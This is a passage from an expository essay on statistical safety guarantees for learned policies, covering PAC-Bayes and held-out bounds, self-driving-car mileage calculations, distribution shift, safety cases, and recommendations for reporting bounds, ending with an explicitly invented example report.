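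The proof requires D to exceed N by a factor that grows with the logarithm of N, and it covers training without explicit regularisation. Nagarajan and Kolter found the same effect experimentally in a wide neural network trained to separate points on two spheres. They also trained image classifiers on datasets of different sizes, and some published bounds got worse with more data. At the rates they measured, ten times as much data would cut the test error by about 63% but make these bounds almost five times as large. This happened with small training batches, and the bounds behaved better with larger ones.

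One objection to this result is that the observed error on the reversed dataset is far above the true error, whereas a safety guarantee only has to rule out an observed error that is far too low. Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, point out that the result depends on this harmless direction and that no such result is possible for one-sided bounds. Nagarajan and Kolter acknowledge that their proof needs two-sided bounds, but they argue that PAC-Bayes bounds, though usually stated as one-sided, have the same limit in their examples. The objection also doesn't show that one-sided uniform convergence works in general, because Ebtekar and colleagues list other learning problems in which it fails.

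*The Price of Robustness* (2026) gives uniform bounds that depend on how stable a classifier's decisions are under the actual data distribution. These bounds can be insensitive to small irregularities in the classifier, but the user needs to know something about the distribution.

A third option is to change the classifier. In the linear example, setting the noise weights to zero leaves a classifier with few weights and a useful bound. Nagarajan and Kolter suggest that compression and added randomness may produce good bounds for neural networks by suppressing similar noise. The bound then applies to the changed network, which is enough if users install that network, as with the compressed language model of Zhu and colleagues.

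### Two cases that the same data cannot distinguish

*Fantastic Generalization Measures are Nowhere to be Found* (Gastpar, Nachum and colleagues, 2023) proves a broader limit that doesn't depend on uniform convergence. The limit applies to any formula that uses only the training data, the learned classifier and the set of possible classifiers. The proof assumes that some classifier in the set makes no errors, and that the setting is *overparameterised*, meaning that no algorithm could learn every task under consideration from the available examples.

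Suppose there are 1,000 images, the set of classifiers includes every possible labelling of them, and the training data are 500 random draws from the images. One algorithm always outputs the same classifier, which happens to be perfect. Another picks a random classifier from those that fit the training data. Its labels for the unseen images are guesses, so it gets half of them wrong, and its error over all the images is about 25% or more.

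Both algorithms can output the same classifier after seeing the same data, so a formula that uses only the classifier and the data must return the same number in both cases. If that number is an estimate halfway between the true errors of 0% and 25%, it is wrong by 12.5 points either way. A valid upper bound must cover the 25% error, so it is about 25 points too high for the perfect classifier. The *VC dimension* is the largest number of inputs that the set of classifiers can label in every possible way. In general, if the number of examples is at most half the VC dimension, no estimator can be reliably accurate to within about 12.5 points.

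Using a formula that accounts for which algorithm produced the classifier helps, but not always. Gastpar and colleagues illustrate this with parity functions, which indicate whether the number of ones among certain input bits is odd or even. Any two different parity functions disagree on exactly half of all inputs, so a learned one is either perfect or wrong half the time. If an algorithm favours some parity functions and the data fit one of them, it will output that function whether or not it is the true one. For the deterministic algorithms they studied, every estimator based on the training data is off by at least 25 percentage points with probability at least 32% on some tasks, given six or more examples.

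These results concern bounds that should be tight for every task. They don't rule out a small gap for one algorithm on one distribution, so they are consistent with the gaps of 6 to 11 points for language models, which depend on a prior that happens to suit the task. Gastpar and colleagues accept that researchers may reasonably disagree about which published bounds fall under their theorems. As Ebtekar and colleagues note, transforming the prior and the posterior in the same way leaves the KL divergence unchanged, so any preference for one kind of policy comes from the designer, not from the PAC-Bayes theorem itself.

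Gastpar, Nachum and colleagues (2025) later showed, in *Which Algorithms Have Tight Generalization Bounds?*, that tight bounds do exist for algorithms stable enough that removing several training examples hardly changes their error. *A Unified Framework for Probability Estimation of Data-Dependent Events* (Feldman, Kale and colleagues, 2026) explains that the error estimate comes from training on the remaining examples and testing on the removed ones. Even this positive result therefore relies on a held-out test. *Data-Dependent Probability Estimation via Sample Amplification* (2026) gives estimators that work without a stability condition, but their accuracy depends on the number of possible inputs, which is enormous for camera images or obstacle fields.

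### The same limits for policies

These theorems all concern classifiers or similar prediction rules, but the one-eighth limit carries over to policies if each environment counts as an input and each failed episode as an error. The limit also requires a set of policies that can succeed in any chosen subset of the environments and fail in the rest. A list of 50 steering rules falls far short of this, because it can produce at most 50 patterns of success and failure and so has a VC dimension of at most 5. A large network that can recognise individual rooms from its camera might come close.

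An example from Feldman and colleagues carries over directly to choosing the best of many policies. Suppose an engineer runs 1,025 policies in the same ten environments. One policy always succeeds, and each of the others succeeds half the time, independently of the rest. There is about a 37% chance that exactly one of the unreliable policies also succeeds in all ten. The engineer then has two policies with perfect records, and no formula applied to those results can identify the reliable one. The true success rate of the chosen policy is equally likely to be 100% or 50%. Ten more runs in fresh environments would expose the unreliable policy in all but one case in 1,024.

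## Which safety claims a loose bound can support

A bound can be far above the true failure rate and still support a safety claim. If a factory can tolerate a robot arm dropping 15% of the parts it picks up, a valid bound of 10.4% is enough to show that the arm meets this limit, whether the true rate is 2% or 9%. This argument works whenever the bound is valid, limits the harm in question and lies below the tolerable level. For dangerous systems, at least one of these conditions is usually hard to meet.

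### Tolerable levels of failure

Majumdar and colleagues guarantee that their simulated vehicle will avoid collisions in at least 87.9% of runs on average, which still allows 1,210 collisions in 10,000 runs. Each run lasts five seconds, so the vehicle could collide every 41 seconds on average. A tighter bound would not have shown the vehicle to be safe, because its measured collision rate was 8.8%, or 880 collisions in 10,000 runs.

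The tolerable failure rate depends on how bad a failure is and how often the system has a chance to fail. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, give the example of civil aircraft, where the usual requirement is less than one catastrophic failure condition in a billion hours of operation. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft that only just met this requirement would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years. In contrast, human surgeons make enough errors in some operations that a moderately dependable robot could reduce the risk.

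Tolerable failure rates are often stated per hour or per flight, while a policy's bound usually applies to one episode. A failure rate of 1% per five-second episode amounts to about seven failures per hour.

### Equal averages, unequal disasters

A bound on average return can meet its target but reveal little about rare, severe failures. Suppose returns lie between 0 and 1,000. Policy A earns 900 in every run. Policy B earns 909 in 99% of runs, but wrecks the robot and earns 0 in the other 1%. Both have an expected return of about 900.

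With 100 runs and 95% confidence, Hoeffding's inequality gives policy A a lower bound of 778 on expected return. Policy B sometimes wrecks the robot, but it has a 37% chance of completing 100 runs without a wreck. If it does, its observed average return is 909 and its lower bound is 787, which is higher than A's. Both bounds are correct, but they apply to expected return, and a safety claim about wrecks needs a bound on the probability of a wreck.

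A lower bound on the average return places some limit on how often disasters happen. If the expected return is at least 778, the expected shortfall from 1,000 is at most 222, so the probability of a run with a return of 0 is at most 22.2%. Counting wrecks directly gives a much tighter limit, since 100 runs without a wreck limit the wreck rate to 3.0%.

The average of the worst 1% of runs would also distinguish the two policies, because it is 900 for A and 0 for B. But the tail bound of Vincent, Feldman and Schwager would be vacuous for this average with fewer than about 15,000 runs. If the tester can define a severe failure in advance, 299 runs without one are enough to bound the rate of such failures at 1%.

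### Very low failure rates

Even after the right failure is defined, its rate can be hard to bound. By the 3/n rule, showing that it happens at most once per billion hours takes three billion failure-free hours, or about 340,000 years for a single machine.

Littlewood and Strigini reach a similar result with Bayesian statistics. For an observer who starts with no opinion about a program's reliability, the chance that it will run for another t hours after t₀ hours without a failure is

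t₀ / (t₀ + t)

A program that has run for 1,000 hours therefore has an even chance of running for another 1,000. It would need to have run for a billion hours already to have an even chance of running for a billion more.

In *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock (2016) made the same calculation for self-driving cars. American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. Showing with 95% confidence that a self-driving car is at least as safe would take 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance. A car twice as safe as human drivers would have only a 22% chance of covering it without a death. Showing that a car's death rate is 20% below the human rate, with an 80% chance that the test succeeds, would take about 11 billion miles, or 500 years for the same fleet.

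Companies can now drive such distances after putting their cars into service. Waymo counts about 271 million driverless miles through June 2026, almost exactly Kalra and Paddock's figure. However, at least one crash involving its cars was fatal. According to the news report *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans*, a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo car in September 2025, fell and was hit by another vehicle. The human death rate includes deaths regardless of fault, so the comparison must include this one. With one death, the required distance rises to about 435 million miles.

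Less severe harms are easier to bound because they are more common. Kalra and Paddock calculate that bounding the injury rate takes only 3.9 million miles. Waymo reports 55 fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths than average human drivers would have had over the same distance, a reduction of 95%. This implies that Waymo had about 3 such crashes, compared with 58 expected for human drivers. If the crashes are independent and the human benchmark is correct, Waymo's rate is at most about 13% of the human rate at 95% confidence.

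Training-data bounds are even further from very low failure rates. At 99% confidence, 1,000 training environments cannot give a PAC-Bayes-kl bound below 0.87%, even if the policy never fails and the KL divergence is zero. *IEC 61508*, a general standard for safety-related electronic systems, highly recommends statistical testing at its strictest level. However, *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that the standard also recognises how difficult it is to demonstrate ultra-high reliability this way.

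### Adding evidence from before the test

A shorter test can be enough if there is already good reason to believe that the system is safe. In *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) combine such prior evidence with test results using *conservative Bayesian inference*. An ordinary Bayesian analysis needs a complete probability distribution for the unknown failure rate, which is hard to justify in detail. Their method needs only a partial belief, such as 90% confidence that a car is at least 100 times safer than human drivers, and finds the least favourable distribution that agrees with it.

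If there have been no deaths, the least favourable distribution gives a 90% probability that the car is exactly 100 times safer than human drivers and a 10% probability that it is barely worse than they are. The odds in favour of safety therefore start at 9 to 1. Each mile without a death raises them slightly, and after 69 million miles they reach the 19 to 1 needed for 95% confidence.

Zhao and colleagues also assume that no car can have a death rate below one in 10¹⁵ miles, because tyres and engines sometimes fail. The right-hand column below applies their theorem with this limit, except in the first row, which gives the exact classical bound.

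| Evidence before the test | Miles needed with no deaths | Miles needed with one death |
|---|---|---|
| None (classical bound) | 275 million | 435 million |
| 90% confidence in the 100-fold target | 69 million | 1.56 billion |
| 10% confidence in the 100-fold target | 476 million | 1.96 billion |

Prior confidence shortens the test only if no deaths occur. When that confidence is strong, a single death multiplies the required distance by more than 20. After a death, the least favourable distribution puts the 90% prior probability on a car so safe that a death would be almost impossible. Under that distribution, the death is strong evidence that the car is one of the unsafe ones.

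The 95% is the probability that the car is safe enough given the prior belief, unlike the confidence level of an ordinary bound, so it is only as good as that belief. Zhao and colleagues suggest basing the belief on a simple backup system, such as one that brings the car to a safe stop, which engineers can verify by conventional methods. A developer's good record provides less support. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that if a method has produced n sufficiently reliable systems in n attempts, an observer with no earlier opinion should expect the next attempt to succeed with probability (n + 1)/(n + 2), which is only 92% after ten successes.

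### When conditions change

All of these calculations assume that the test conditions match those in deployment. When they don't, an extension of PAC-Bayes Control uses the cap mentioned earlier, a number B that limits the KL divergence between the deployment distribution and the training distribution. If q is the ordinary bound, the new one is the largest q′ for which

kl( q′ ‖ q ) ≤ B

This works because the failure rates in the two distributions cannot differ by more, in KL divergence, than the distributions themselves.

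Majumdar and colleagues tested the extension on a simulated vehicle among cylinders with radii between 0.1 and 1.1 metres. Small cylinders were more common in training, but all radii were equally likely in deployment, so the average radius was 0.11 metres larger there. They had designed both distributions, so they could calculate that B = 0.0819 was enough. With 5,000 training environments, they guaranteed a success rate of 80.3% in deployment, and the estimated true rate was 91.8%.

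Most of this gap comes from the cap. The ordinary bound on the failure rate for the training distribution was 7.0%, and the formula turns this into 19.4%, close to the reported 19.7%. More data would not help much, because even if the designer knew that the failure rate in training conditions was exactly the estimated 5.4%, the bound for deployment would be about 16.6%.

The same cap does far more relative damage to a very low failure rate:

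| Cap on the KL divergence, B | A bound of 7% becomes | A bound of 0.01% becomes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 10.9% | 0.38% |
| 0.0819 | 19.4% | 1.9% |
| 0.5 | 42.9% | 8.6% |

A cap of 0.01 raises the lower bound 38-fold because a small change in conditions can make a very rare kind of environment much more common.

Vincent, Feldman and Schwager use a simpler cap, α, on how much more often a run can exceed any given cost in reality than in the simulator. The bound on the failure rate rises by α. After 100 runs without a failure, an α of 2 percentage points raises it from 3.0% to 5.0%. With the same α, bounding the 95th percentile of the real cost requires bounding the 97th percentile in the simulator, which raises the minimum number of runs from 59 to 99. If α is 5 points or more, no number of runs is enough to bound the 95th percentile.

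The paper tested this on the simulated Ant by varying the noise in its starting position. The bound held with at least the intended confidence whenever the failure rate rose by no more than the cap. The paper calls the change in noise a sim-to-real mismatch, but the "real" robot was another simulation, so the test confirms the formula and doesn't show what α should be for hardware.

α is hard to find. Suppose a policy never fails in the simulator and the user wants to show that it fails at most 2% of the time on the real robot. This takes 149 real runs without a failure, and those runs would be enough to certify the robot without any simulation. A cap is therefore most useful when it comes from another source, such as measurements of how the conditions differ.

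Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, take this approach for a car that has driven safely through winter and must now be certified for summer. In their example, dangerous situations make up 14% of winter driving and 9% of summer driving, and they use this difference to justify 90% confidence that summer is no more dangerous for the car. Under the least favourable assumptions, 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios replace only about 120 summer ones. More winter driving cannot remove the 10% doubt about whether the winter record applies to summer.

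Zhao and colleagues found the same sensitivity when a company moves to a new city. After driving 69 million miles without a death in the first city, the company needs another 19 million miles in the second if it is 99% sure that the second is no more dangerous, and 170 million if it is only 80% sure.

An Insurance Institute for Highway Safety study, summarised in ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo driverless cars crash less often than human drivers, IIHS study finds*, found that Waymo's crash rate was 76% below that of human drivers in Phoenix, 35% below it in San Francisco and 4% above it in Austin. The Austin sample was small, so the difference may be partly chance. Jacobs notes in *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* that the cars drove mostly on city streets, not highways. The combined figure of 68% fewer crashes therefore can't be applied to highways.

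### Policies that keep learning

Further training can also change the policy while the conditions stay the same. A held-out bound applies only to the frozen version that was tested, so it doesn't cover an updated policy. Littlewood and Strigini warn that even a bug fix can introduce a worse fault than the one it removes, and that only long operation afterwards can show that it hasn't.

A company can test every version on fresh runs and divide the bound's failure probability, δ, among them. If it doesn't know how many versions there will be, it can use δ/(k(k + 1)) for version k, since these values never add up to more than δ. With δ = 0.05, the twelfth version needs about 2.7 times as many clean runs as a single policy would for the same bound, and the hundredth needs about 4.1 times as many. This correction is manageable, but having to test every version separately is a greater burden.

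Zhao and colleagues' calculation for a new city also applies to a new version of the software, which would need the same 19 or 170 million extra miles. SPoRt avoids new tests by limiting how far a policy can change from a safe one, but this works only for short episodes and small changes.

A bound can apply to a robot that learns during a job, provided the robot starts every job from the same state and then discards what it learned. Its learning rule is then part of a fixed policy, and the tester can count each complete job as one episode. If the robot keeps what it has learned, later jobs involve a different policy and the bound no longer applies.

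### Opponents that adapt

A bound on an average failure rate offers little protection against an attacker. If a policy fails in 1% of environments, an attacker who can find and recreate one of those environments can make the policy fail every time. An attacker who tries environments at random has a 95% chance of finding a failure within 299 attempts. A tester would need the same number of runs, all without a failure, to certify with 95% confidence that the failure rate is at most 1%.

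A cap on the change in distribution doesn't help either. Restricting the environments to the 1% where the policy fails gives a KL divergence of ln 100, about 4.6, and with a cap that large, the bound on the failure rate is 100%.

A tester can instead treat attackers as the data points. If 59 people, chosen independently from a pool, each spend a day trying to make the policy fail and none succeeds, then with 95% confidence, at most 5% of the pool would succeed in a day. This bound does not cover more skilled attackers. It also does not cover people who share what they discover, because their attempts are not independent.

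### The bound as part of a safety case

A *safety case* is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. A statistical bound can support one step of that argument. Suppose a warehouse's robots pass people 200,000 times a year, and the operator will tolerate one injury in ten years. Tests without a failure show that the policy steers dangerously close to people in at most 1% of passes, or 2,000 times a year. To meet the operator's limit, an emergency stop then has to prevent injury in all but one of every 20,000 such passes.

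This requirement may be impossible to demonstrate. Littlewood and Strigini report that guidelines for the British nuclear industry never allowed anyone to assume that safety-critical software fails less often than once in 10,000 demands. If the operator ran 1,497 clean tests instead of 299, the bound on dangerous passes would fall to 0.2%, and the emergency stop would be allowed to fail once in 4,000 cases. Even when a loose bound is valid, a safety case that uses it needs other safeguards to be more reliable.

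The emergency stop's failure rate also has to hold in the situations where the policy fails. If glare blinds a camera that both systems use, they will tend to fail together. Littlewood and Strigini describe the same effect in programs written by separate teams, where an input that makes one program fail is often difficult for the others too. Multiplying two failure rates measured in ordinary conditions can therefore make the combination look much safer than it is.

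Several standards describe what else the argument needs. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) reviews those for self-driving cars. *ISO 26262* requires engineers to rate each hazard by its severity, how often the car is exposed to it and how easily someone could control it. *ISO 21448* covers harm that occurs when nothing has broken, for example because a sensor cannot see well enough. *ISO/PAS 8800* adapts both to AI components, and *UL 4600* sets out how to examine the evidence for safety claims. An approach called *Assurance 2.0* also calls for explicit *defeaters*, which are reasons the argument might be wrong. For a statistical bound, these could include dependent runs, an inaccurate simulator or a difference between the tested and installed versions.

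Salako and Muhammad find that recording only the total number of failures can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions, even when assessors try to use the data conservatively. In their example, a monitor checks a car's planned movements and either allows them or intervenes. In 50,000 checks, it intervenes twice without need and misses two real dangers. A log that records only "four failures" does not distinguish these errors, although a missed danger is usually much worse than unnecessary braking.

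The choice of denominator also matters. Two missed dangers in 50,000 checks is a rate of 0.004%. But if only 40 of those checks involved a real danger, the monitor missed 5% of the dangers, and the exact upper bound at 95% confidence is 14.9%. Both rates are correct, but a safety case that relies on the monitor as a safeguard needs the second.

### Worthwhile guarantee or false assurance

People who favour conservative guarantees argue that a modest claim with stated assumptions is better than a confident guess. Zhao and colleagues conclude that even limited prior knowledge can support useful claims, although some reliability targets will remain too high to verify. Designers can also use a bound to work out how much protection the rest of the system has to provide.

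The opposing worry is that people will take a proven number to show more than its proof covers. Zhao and colleagues show that an assumption that is cautious for one measure of reliability can be too optimistic for another, so even assessors can be misled if they assume that every result from a "conservative" method is safe. Refusing to use numbers also causes problems. Littlewood and Strigini report that guidelines for aircraft software set no numerical limit on software errors because no available method could demonstrate one with enough confidence. If the limit of one catastrophic failure in a billion hours comes from a risk analysis of the whole aircraft, an analysis that leaves out software errors does not show that the aircraft meets it.

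Presenting a bound as a complete safety claim risks false assurance, but that is a weak reason not to compute the bound. For a sorting robot whose mistakes cost a few cents, a 10% bound on the error rate may be enough. The PAC-Bayes guarantees that Majumdar, Hsu and their colleagues computed for robots allow failures in roughly 7% to 70% of runs. For a robot that could kill someone, guarantees of that size can at most show how often another safeguard will have to step in.

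## How to report a bound so that it can be compared

Readers need more than the final number to compare two guarantees or check one. For example, a bound of 10% on a robot's failure rate and a bound of 0.10 on a predictor's squared error look alike in a table, but they limit different quantities.

Published guidance covers part of this, mostly for ordinary test results. In *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science*, Kress-Gazit and colleagues (2024) criticise papers that give a success rate with little information about the number of runs, the starting conditions or what counted as a success. They ask for those details, a statistical analysis and a description of the failures. Vincent and colleagues add that testers should write a plan before the first run that states the number of runs and the rule for drawing starting conditions. They also have the user specify confidence and tightness separately.

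*Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (Agarwal, Schwarzer et al., 2021) shows that comparisons of learning algorithms based on a few training runs can change once statistical uncertainty is included, and it recommends reporting intervals instead of single averages. *Tighter Risk Certificates for Neural Networks* (Pérez-Ortiz, Rivasplata et al., 2021) computes PAC-Bayes bounds for image classifiers and prints the test error next to each bound, with separate columns for a randomly drawn network, the network with the average weights, and a vote among several networks.

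A bound for a policy needs these details and some others, because more can vary between one policy's bound and the next.

### What to state

1. The bounded quantity and its range. The report should name the event or score, the length of an episode and any discount. A robot that earns 5 per step has a return of 5,000 over 1,000 steps without discounting, but only 497 over 500 steps with γ = 0.99. The range matters because most penalties grow in proportion to it, yet Zitouni and colleagues leave out the maximum reward. If a program does the scoring, the quantity is what that program accepts. In programming, for example, Zhu and colleagues bound how often the model's code passes the supplied unit tests, and code can pass those and still contain a bug.

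2. The population of new cases. The description should be precise enough for someone else to draw another case. "Database questions" is too vague for the Text-to-SQL bound, which is far weaker for new databases than for new questions about the old ones.

3. The number of independent data points, and what counts as one. Tasdighi and colleagues give the number of episodes but not the number of points in the formula, and the validity of their certificates depends on the difference.

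4. The failure probability, δ, and how many bounds share it. Majumdar and colleagues give guaranteed success rates of 87.9%, 70.6% and 88.6% in the captions of their opening figures without a failure probability, so a reader who quotes a caption loses half of the guarantee. The four main bounds for the language model have δ = 0.05 each, which guarantees that all four hold together with only 80% confidence.

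5. Where the prior came from. The report should say which data shaped the prior and when the designer fixed it. This includes any pretrained network inside the policy, since a base model that had already seen the prompts would undermine the bound of Zhu and colleagues.

6. Which constants someone proved and which someone estimated. In PAC-Bayes Soft Actor-Critic (PB-SAC), for example, the mixing time is an estimate.

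7. Whether the certified policy is the one that users will run. PB-SAC installs the network with the average weights but certifies random draws around it. Settings outside the weights count too. Zhu and colleagues sampled answers at temperature 1 and stopped them at 4,096 tokens, so a company that lowers the temperature is running a different policy, possibly a better one, without a certificate.

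### Four numbers side by side

Every report should give the training error, the error on fresh cases with its interval, the bound, and a held-out bound from the same evaluation budget. The held-out bound usually needs no extra runs, because if the designer has already tested the policy on fresh cases, the exact binomial formula can compute the bound from those results. If no cases are left for a test, the designer can train a second policy on part of the data and test it on the rest, so that both bounds use the same total number of cases.

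The grasping arm of Majumdar and colleagues shows why the fourth number is useful. The PAC-Bayes bound on its failure rate is 29.4%. In tests on 1,000 new objects, it failed on 18.0%, with a 95% interval of 15.7% to 20.5%. Those tests give a held-out bound of 21.0% at 99% confidence, the same confidence as the PAC-Bayes bound. A user who sees only the PAC-Bayes bound and the test failure rate might conclude that theory can't guarantee a failure rate much below 29%, although the designers already had the data for a bound 8.4 points lower.

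The fourth number also helps to interpret a large gap between the observed return and the certificate. Zitouni and colleagues treat a large gap as a warning against deployment and a small one as evidence that the observed return is reliable. But a high mixing estimate widens the gap as much for a good policy as for a bad one. If a held-out bound from the same episodes is close to the observed return, the large gap is more likely to come from the certificate's formula than from the policy.

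### What "non-vacuous" means

A bound is non-vacuous only if it is tighter than the trivial bound, which holds for any policy. For a lower bound on return, the trivial bound is the lowest possible return, which is not zero if rewards can be negative. For an upper bound on squared error, it is the largest possible squared error.

Many authors use "non-vacuous" in a stronger sense, and the sense can change within one paper. Zhu and colleagues call their main bounds non-vacuous because they exceed both random guessing and the base model's accuracy. In the caption of their ablation figure, they call bounds below zero vacuous. In an appendix, they test each student on the three domains it was not trained for and describe all twelve bounds as non-vacuous, although only nine exceed the base model's accuracy. The Text-to-SQL student's bound on mathematics is 4 points below the base model's accuracy.

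None of these definitions is wrong, but a reader can't tell from the word alone whether training improved performance. A report should give the trivial value and a named baseline, such as the untrained model or the controller now in use, and score the baseline on the same cases. Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues also list the test error of the prior. If the prior already performs nearly as well as the final network, the last stage of training contributed little to a good bound.

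### Every training run

A bound applies to one trained policy, so a single training run is enough to certify it, but a claim about the training method needs several runs. Zhu and colleagues list one seed for both stages of training, so their bounds certify four particular adapters but give little idea of how much the results would vary if someone repeated the training.

Tasdighi and colleagues set a better example by tabulating the training error, test error and bounds for all 75 policies, including the failures. Of the 300 bounds in their tables, eight are above 1, all for the novice Hopper. The five training seeds for that robot show why a reader needs them all:

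| Novice Hopper | Seed 1 | Seed 2 | Seed 3 | Seed 4 | Seed 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PAC-Bayes bound | 0.759 | 0.868 | 0.269 | 1.011 | 0.218 |
| Six-step recursive bound | 0.528 | 2.148 | 1.629 | 2.850 | 0.215 |

Recursion tightens the bound by 30% on seed 1, makes no difference on seed 5, and makes the bound between 2.5 and 6 times as large on the other three seeds, so reporting only one seed could mislead. The box plots of tightness in the same paper leave out outliers "for clarity", which is a poor choice for certificates because the outliers are the cases where the method failed. The interquartile mean that Agarwal and colleagues recommend is a sensible summary of how well an algorithm usually learns, but it has the same drawback here because it drops the worst quarter of the scores, which a safety reader wants to see, along with the best quarter.

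Averaging also weakens the guarantee. Each bound in these tables is a mean over five repetitions of the fitting procedure, and it is certain to exceed the mean of the five errors only if all five bounds hold. With a failure probability of 0.035 for each of the five, confidence drops from 96.5% to 82.5%. Reporting the five bounds separately would avoid this.

A report should include failed certificates even if the designer can explain the failures. Leaving out runs in which training diverged, or robots for which the bound was vacuous, makes the method look more reliable than it is.

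### Comparisons that mislead

Normalisation is the easiest thing to get wrong. Tasdighi and colleagues write that they normalise squared errors by the maximum observed return, which could mean dividing by the maximum or, as is normal for squared errors, by its square. Suppose the maximum is 500. The expert Ant's bound of 0.073 then limits the typical prediction error to 135 if they divided by the square, but to 6 if they divided by the maximum itself. The maximum also differs from robot to robot, so equal bounds for the Ant and the Hopper can correspond to very different errors in rewards. A report can prevent these problems by also giving the bound in its original units and the number it was divided by.

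Relative measures don't show the absolute level of performance. Vincent and colleagues make this point about the odds ratio, a common way to compare two success rates. The odds ratio is 2.02 both for policies that succeed 2% and 1% of the time, which are useless, and for policies that succeed 99% and 98% of the time, which may be ready for use.

Another mistake is to pick the tightest of several bounds afterwards without correcting for the choice. The correction can be small. The 4 bits that Zhu and colleagues added for choosing among ten levels of rounding loosen the main penalty in mathematics by only about 0.002 percentage points. The correction is larger when there is little data. For 100 runs at 95% confidence, choosing among four bounds raises Hoeffding's penalty from 12.2 to 14.8 percentage points. The designer should either list every bound they computed and explain how δ covers them,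 or name the main bound before seeing the data. Agarwal and colleagues describe the equivalent problem for ordinary scores, where some papers report the best score reached during training and others report the final score, so the two can't be compared.

Some comparisons are between a bound on one quantity and a measured value of another. Zhu and colleagues repeat their Text-to-SQL calculation for the reward used in training, which is 1 for a correct query, 0 for a wrong one and −1 for a malformed one. They call the result, 0.56, an accuracy bound and compare it with the accuracies of the student (0.64) and the base model (0.04). The average reward is the accuracy minus the share of malformed queries, so a lower bound on reward is also a lower bound on accuracy. However, the base model's average reward could be far below 0.04 if many of its queries are malformed.

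The reported gap of 0.08 also looks too small. Rewards from −1 to 1 have a range of 2, which doubles every penalty. With the paper's 4,096 scored prompts, the corollary subtracts about 0.12, so the bound could not be above 0.52. The reported gap is close to the 0.074 that Theorem 1 gives without the subsampling term, but leaving out that term would require scores for all 2.5 million training prompts. A report that listed the range, the number of scored prompts and each penalty would let a reader check the gap quickly.

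Reporting two numbers for one policy can cause similar confusion. The tables of Tasdighi and colleagues list a "Bound" and a "Last Portion" for each recursive certificate, without explaining what the second one limits. For the expert Ant with seed 1, the six-step certificate has a "Bound" of 0.073 and a "Last Portion" of 0.053. The non-recursive bound with a learned prior is 0.057, so recursion appears worse by the first number and better by the second.

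### The four PAC-Bayes cases

The table applies these items to one result from each paper. "Not given" marks what a reader would need and cannot find.

| Item | Majumdar and colleagues, grasping arm | Tasdighi and colleagues, expert Ant, seed 1 | Zitouni and colleagues, HalfCheetah | Zhu and colleagues, mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bounded quantity | Rate of failed grasps | Squared error of a return predictor | Expected discounted return over 500 steps | Rate of answers the checker accepts |
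| Range | 0 to 1 | Maximum error not given | Maximum reward not given | 0 to 1 |
| New cases | Simulated objects from the same collection | New episodes of the same simulated robot | New episodes of the same simulated robot | Prompts from the same source |
| Independent data points | 2,000 objects | Not given (100 episodes) | 100 episodes in two parts, sizes not given | 456,285 prompts, of which 4,096 scored |
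| δ | 0.01 | 0.035 in total | 0.1 | 0.05 |
| Bounds at that δ | One per result | Four per policy, each separate | 50 per training run, each separate | One per domain |
| Source of the prior | Fixed in advance, near zero | Earlier portions of the episodes | Moving average of earlier posteriors | Length of description, given the base model |
| Unproved inputs | None within the simulator | Independence of the thinned steps | Mixing time, effect of the weights | Base model's independence from the prompts |
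| What the certificate covers | A fresh random draw for each object | A predictor, not the policy | Random draws, while the actor is their mean | The compressed student, at temperature 1 |
| Training error | Not given | 0.040 | Not given separately | Accuracy shown in a chart |
| Fresh-test error | 18.0% | 0.040, interval not given | Not given separately | Not given separately |
| Bound | 29.4% | 0.073 | Shown only as a curve | 10.9 points below the accuracy |
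| Held-out bound | Not given (21.0% from the test objects) | Not given | Not given | Not given (about 2 points below the accuracy with 4,096 fresh prompts) |
| Trivial value | 100% | Not given | Not given | 0%, with the base model as baseline |
| Training runs | One result | Five seeds, all listed | Number not given | One seed |

None of the four papers gives a held-out bound for the same quantity and population, although each used enough evaluation runs to compute one. The two bounds for walking robots are also reported without the figures needed to convert them into original units, so they can't be compared, even though both are for robots simulated in the same physics engine.

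### A model report

All of the items fit into a paragraph. The policy below is invented, but its bounds follow from the PAC-Bayes-kl and exact binomial formulas.

> Policy HD-4 steers a delivery robot through simulated hospital corridors. We bound the share of 60-second trips with at least one collision, which lies between 0 and 1, so the trivial bound is 100%. The guarantee covers new layouts from version 2.1 of our layout generator, but not real hospitals. Each data point is one layout, including the furniture, people's movements and the robot's starting position. We trained the prior on 500 layouts, froze it, and trained the posterior on another 2,000 (KL divergence 12). The training collision rate was 3.0% over 20,000 runs, each pairing a newly drawn policy with a random training layout. In 500 fresh layouts, the robot collided in 19, or 3.8% (95% interval 2.3% to 5.9%). The hospital's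 current controller, our baseline, collided in 46 of the same 500 layouts (9.2%). The PAC-Bayes bound is 6.7% with δ = 0.025, of which 0.005 covers the estimate of the training rate. The held-out bound from the 500 fresh runs is 5.9%, also with δ = 0.025. Both bounds hold together with at least 95% confidence, and we computed no others for this policy. Neither uses an estimated constant. The installed robot draws new weights from the posterior before every trip, as it did in the tests. We trained with five seeds and chose seed 1 for installation before training began. The PAC-Bayes bounds for seeds 1 to 5 are 6.7%, 7.4%, 6.9%, 41% and 8.8%, each with its own δ of 0.025. Training diverged on seed 4.
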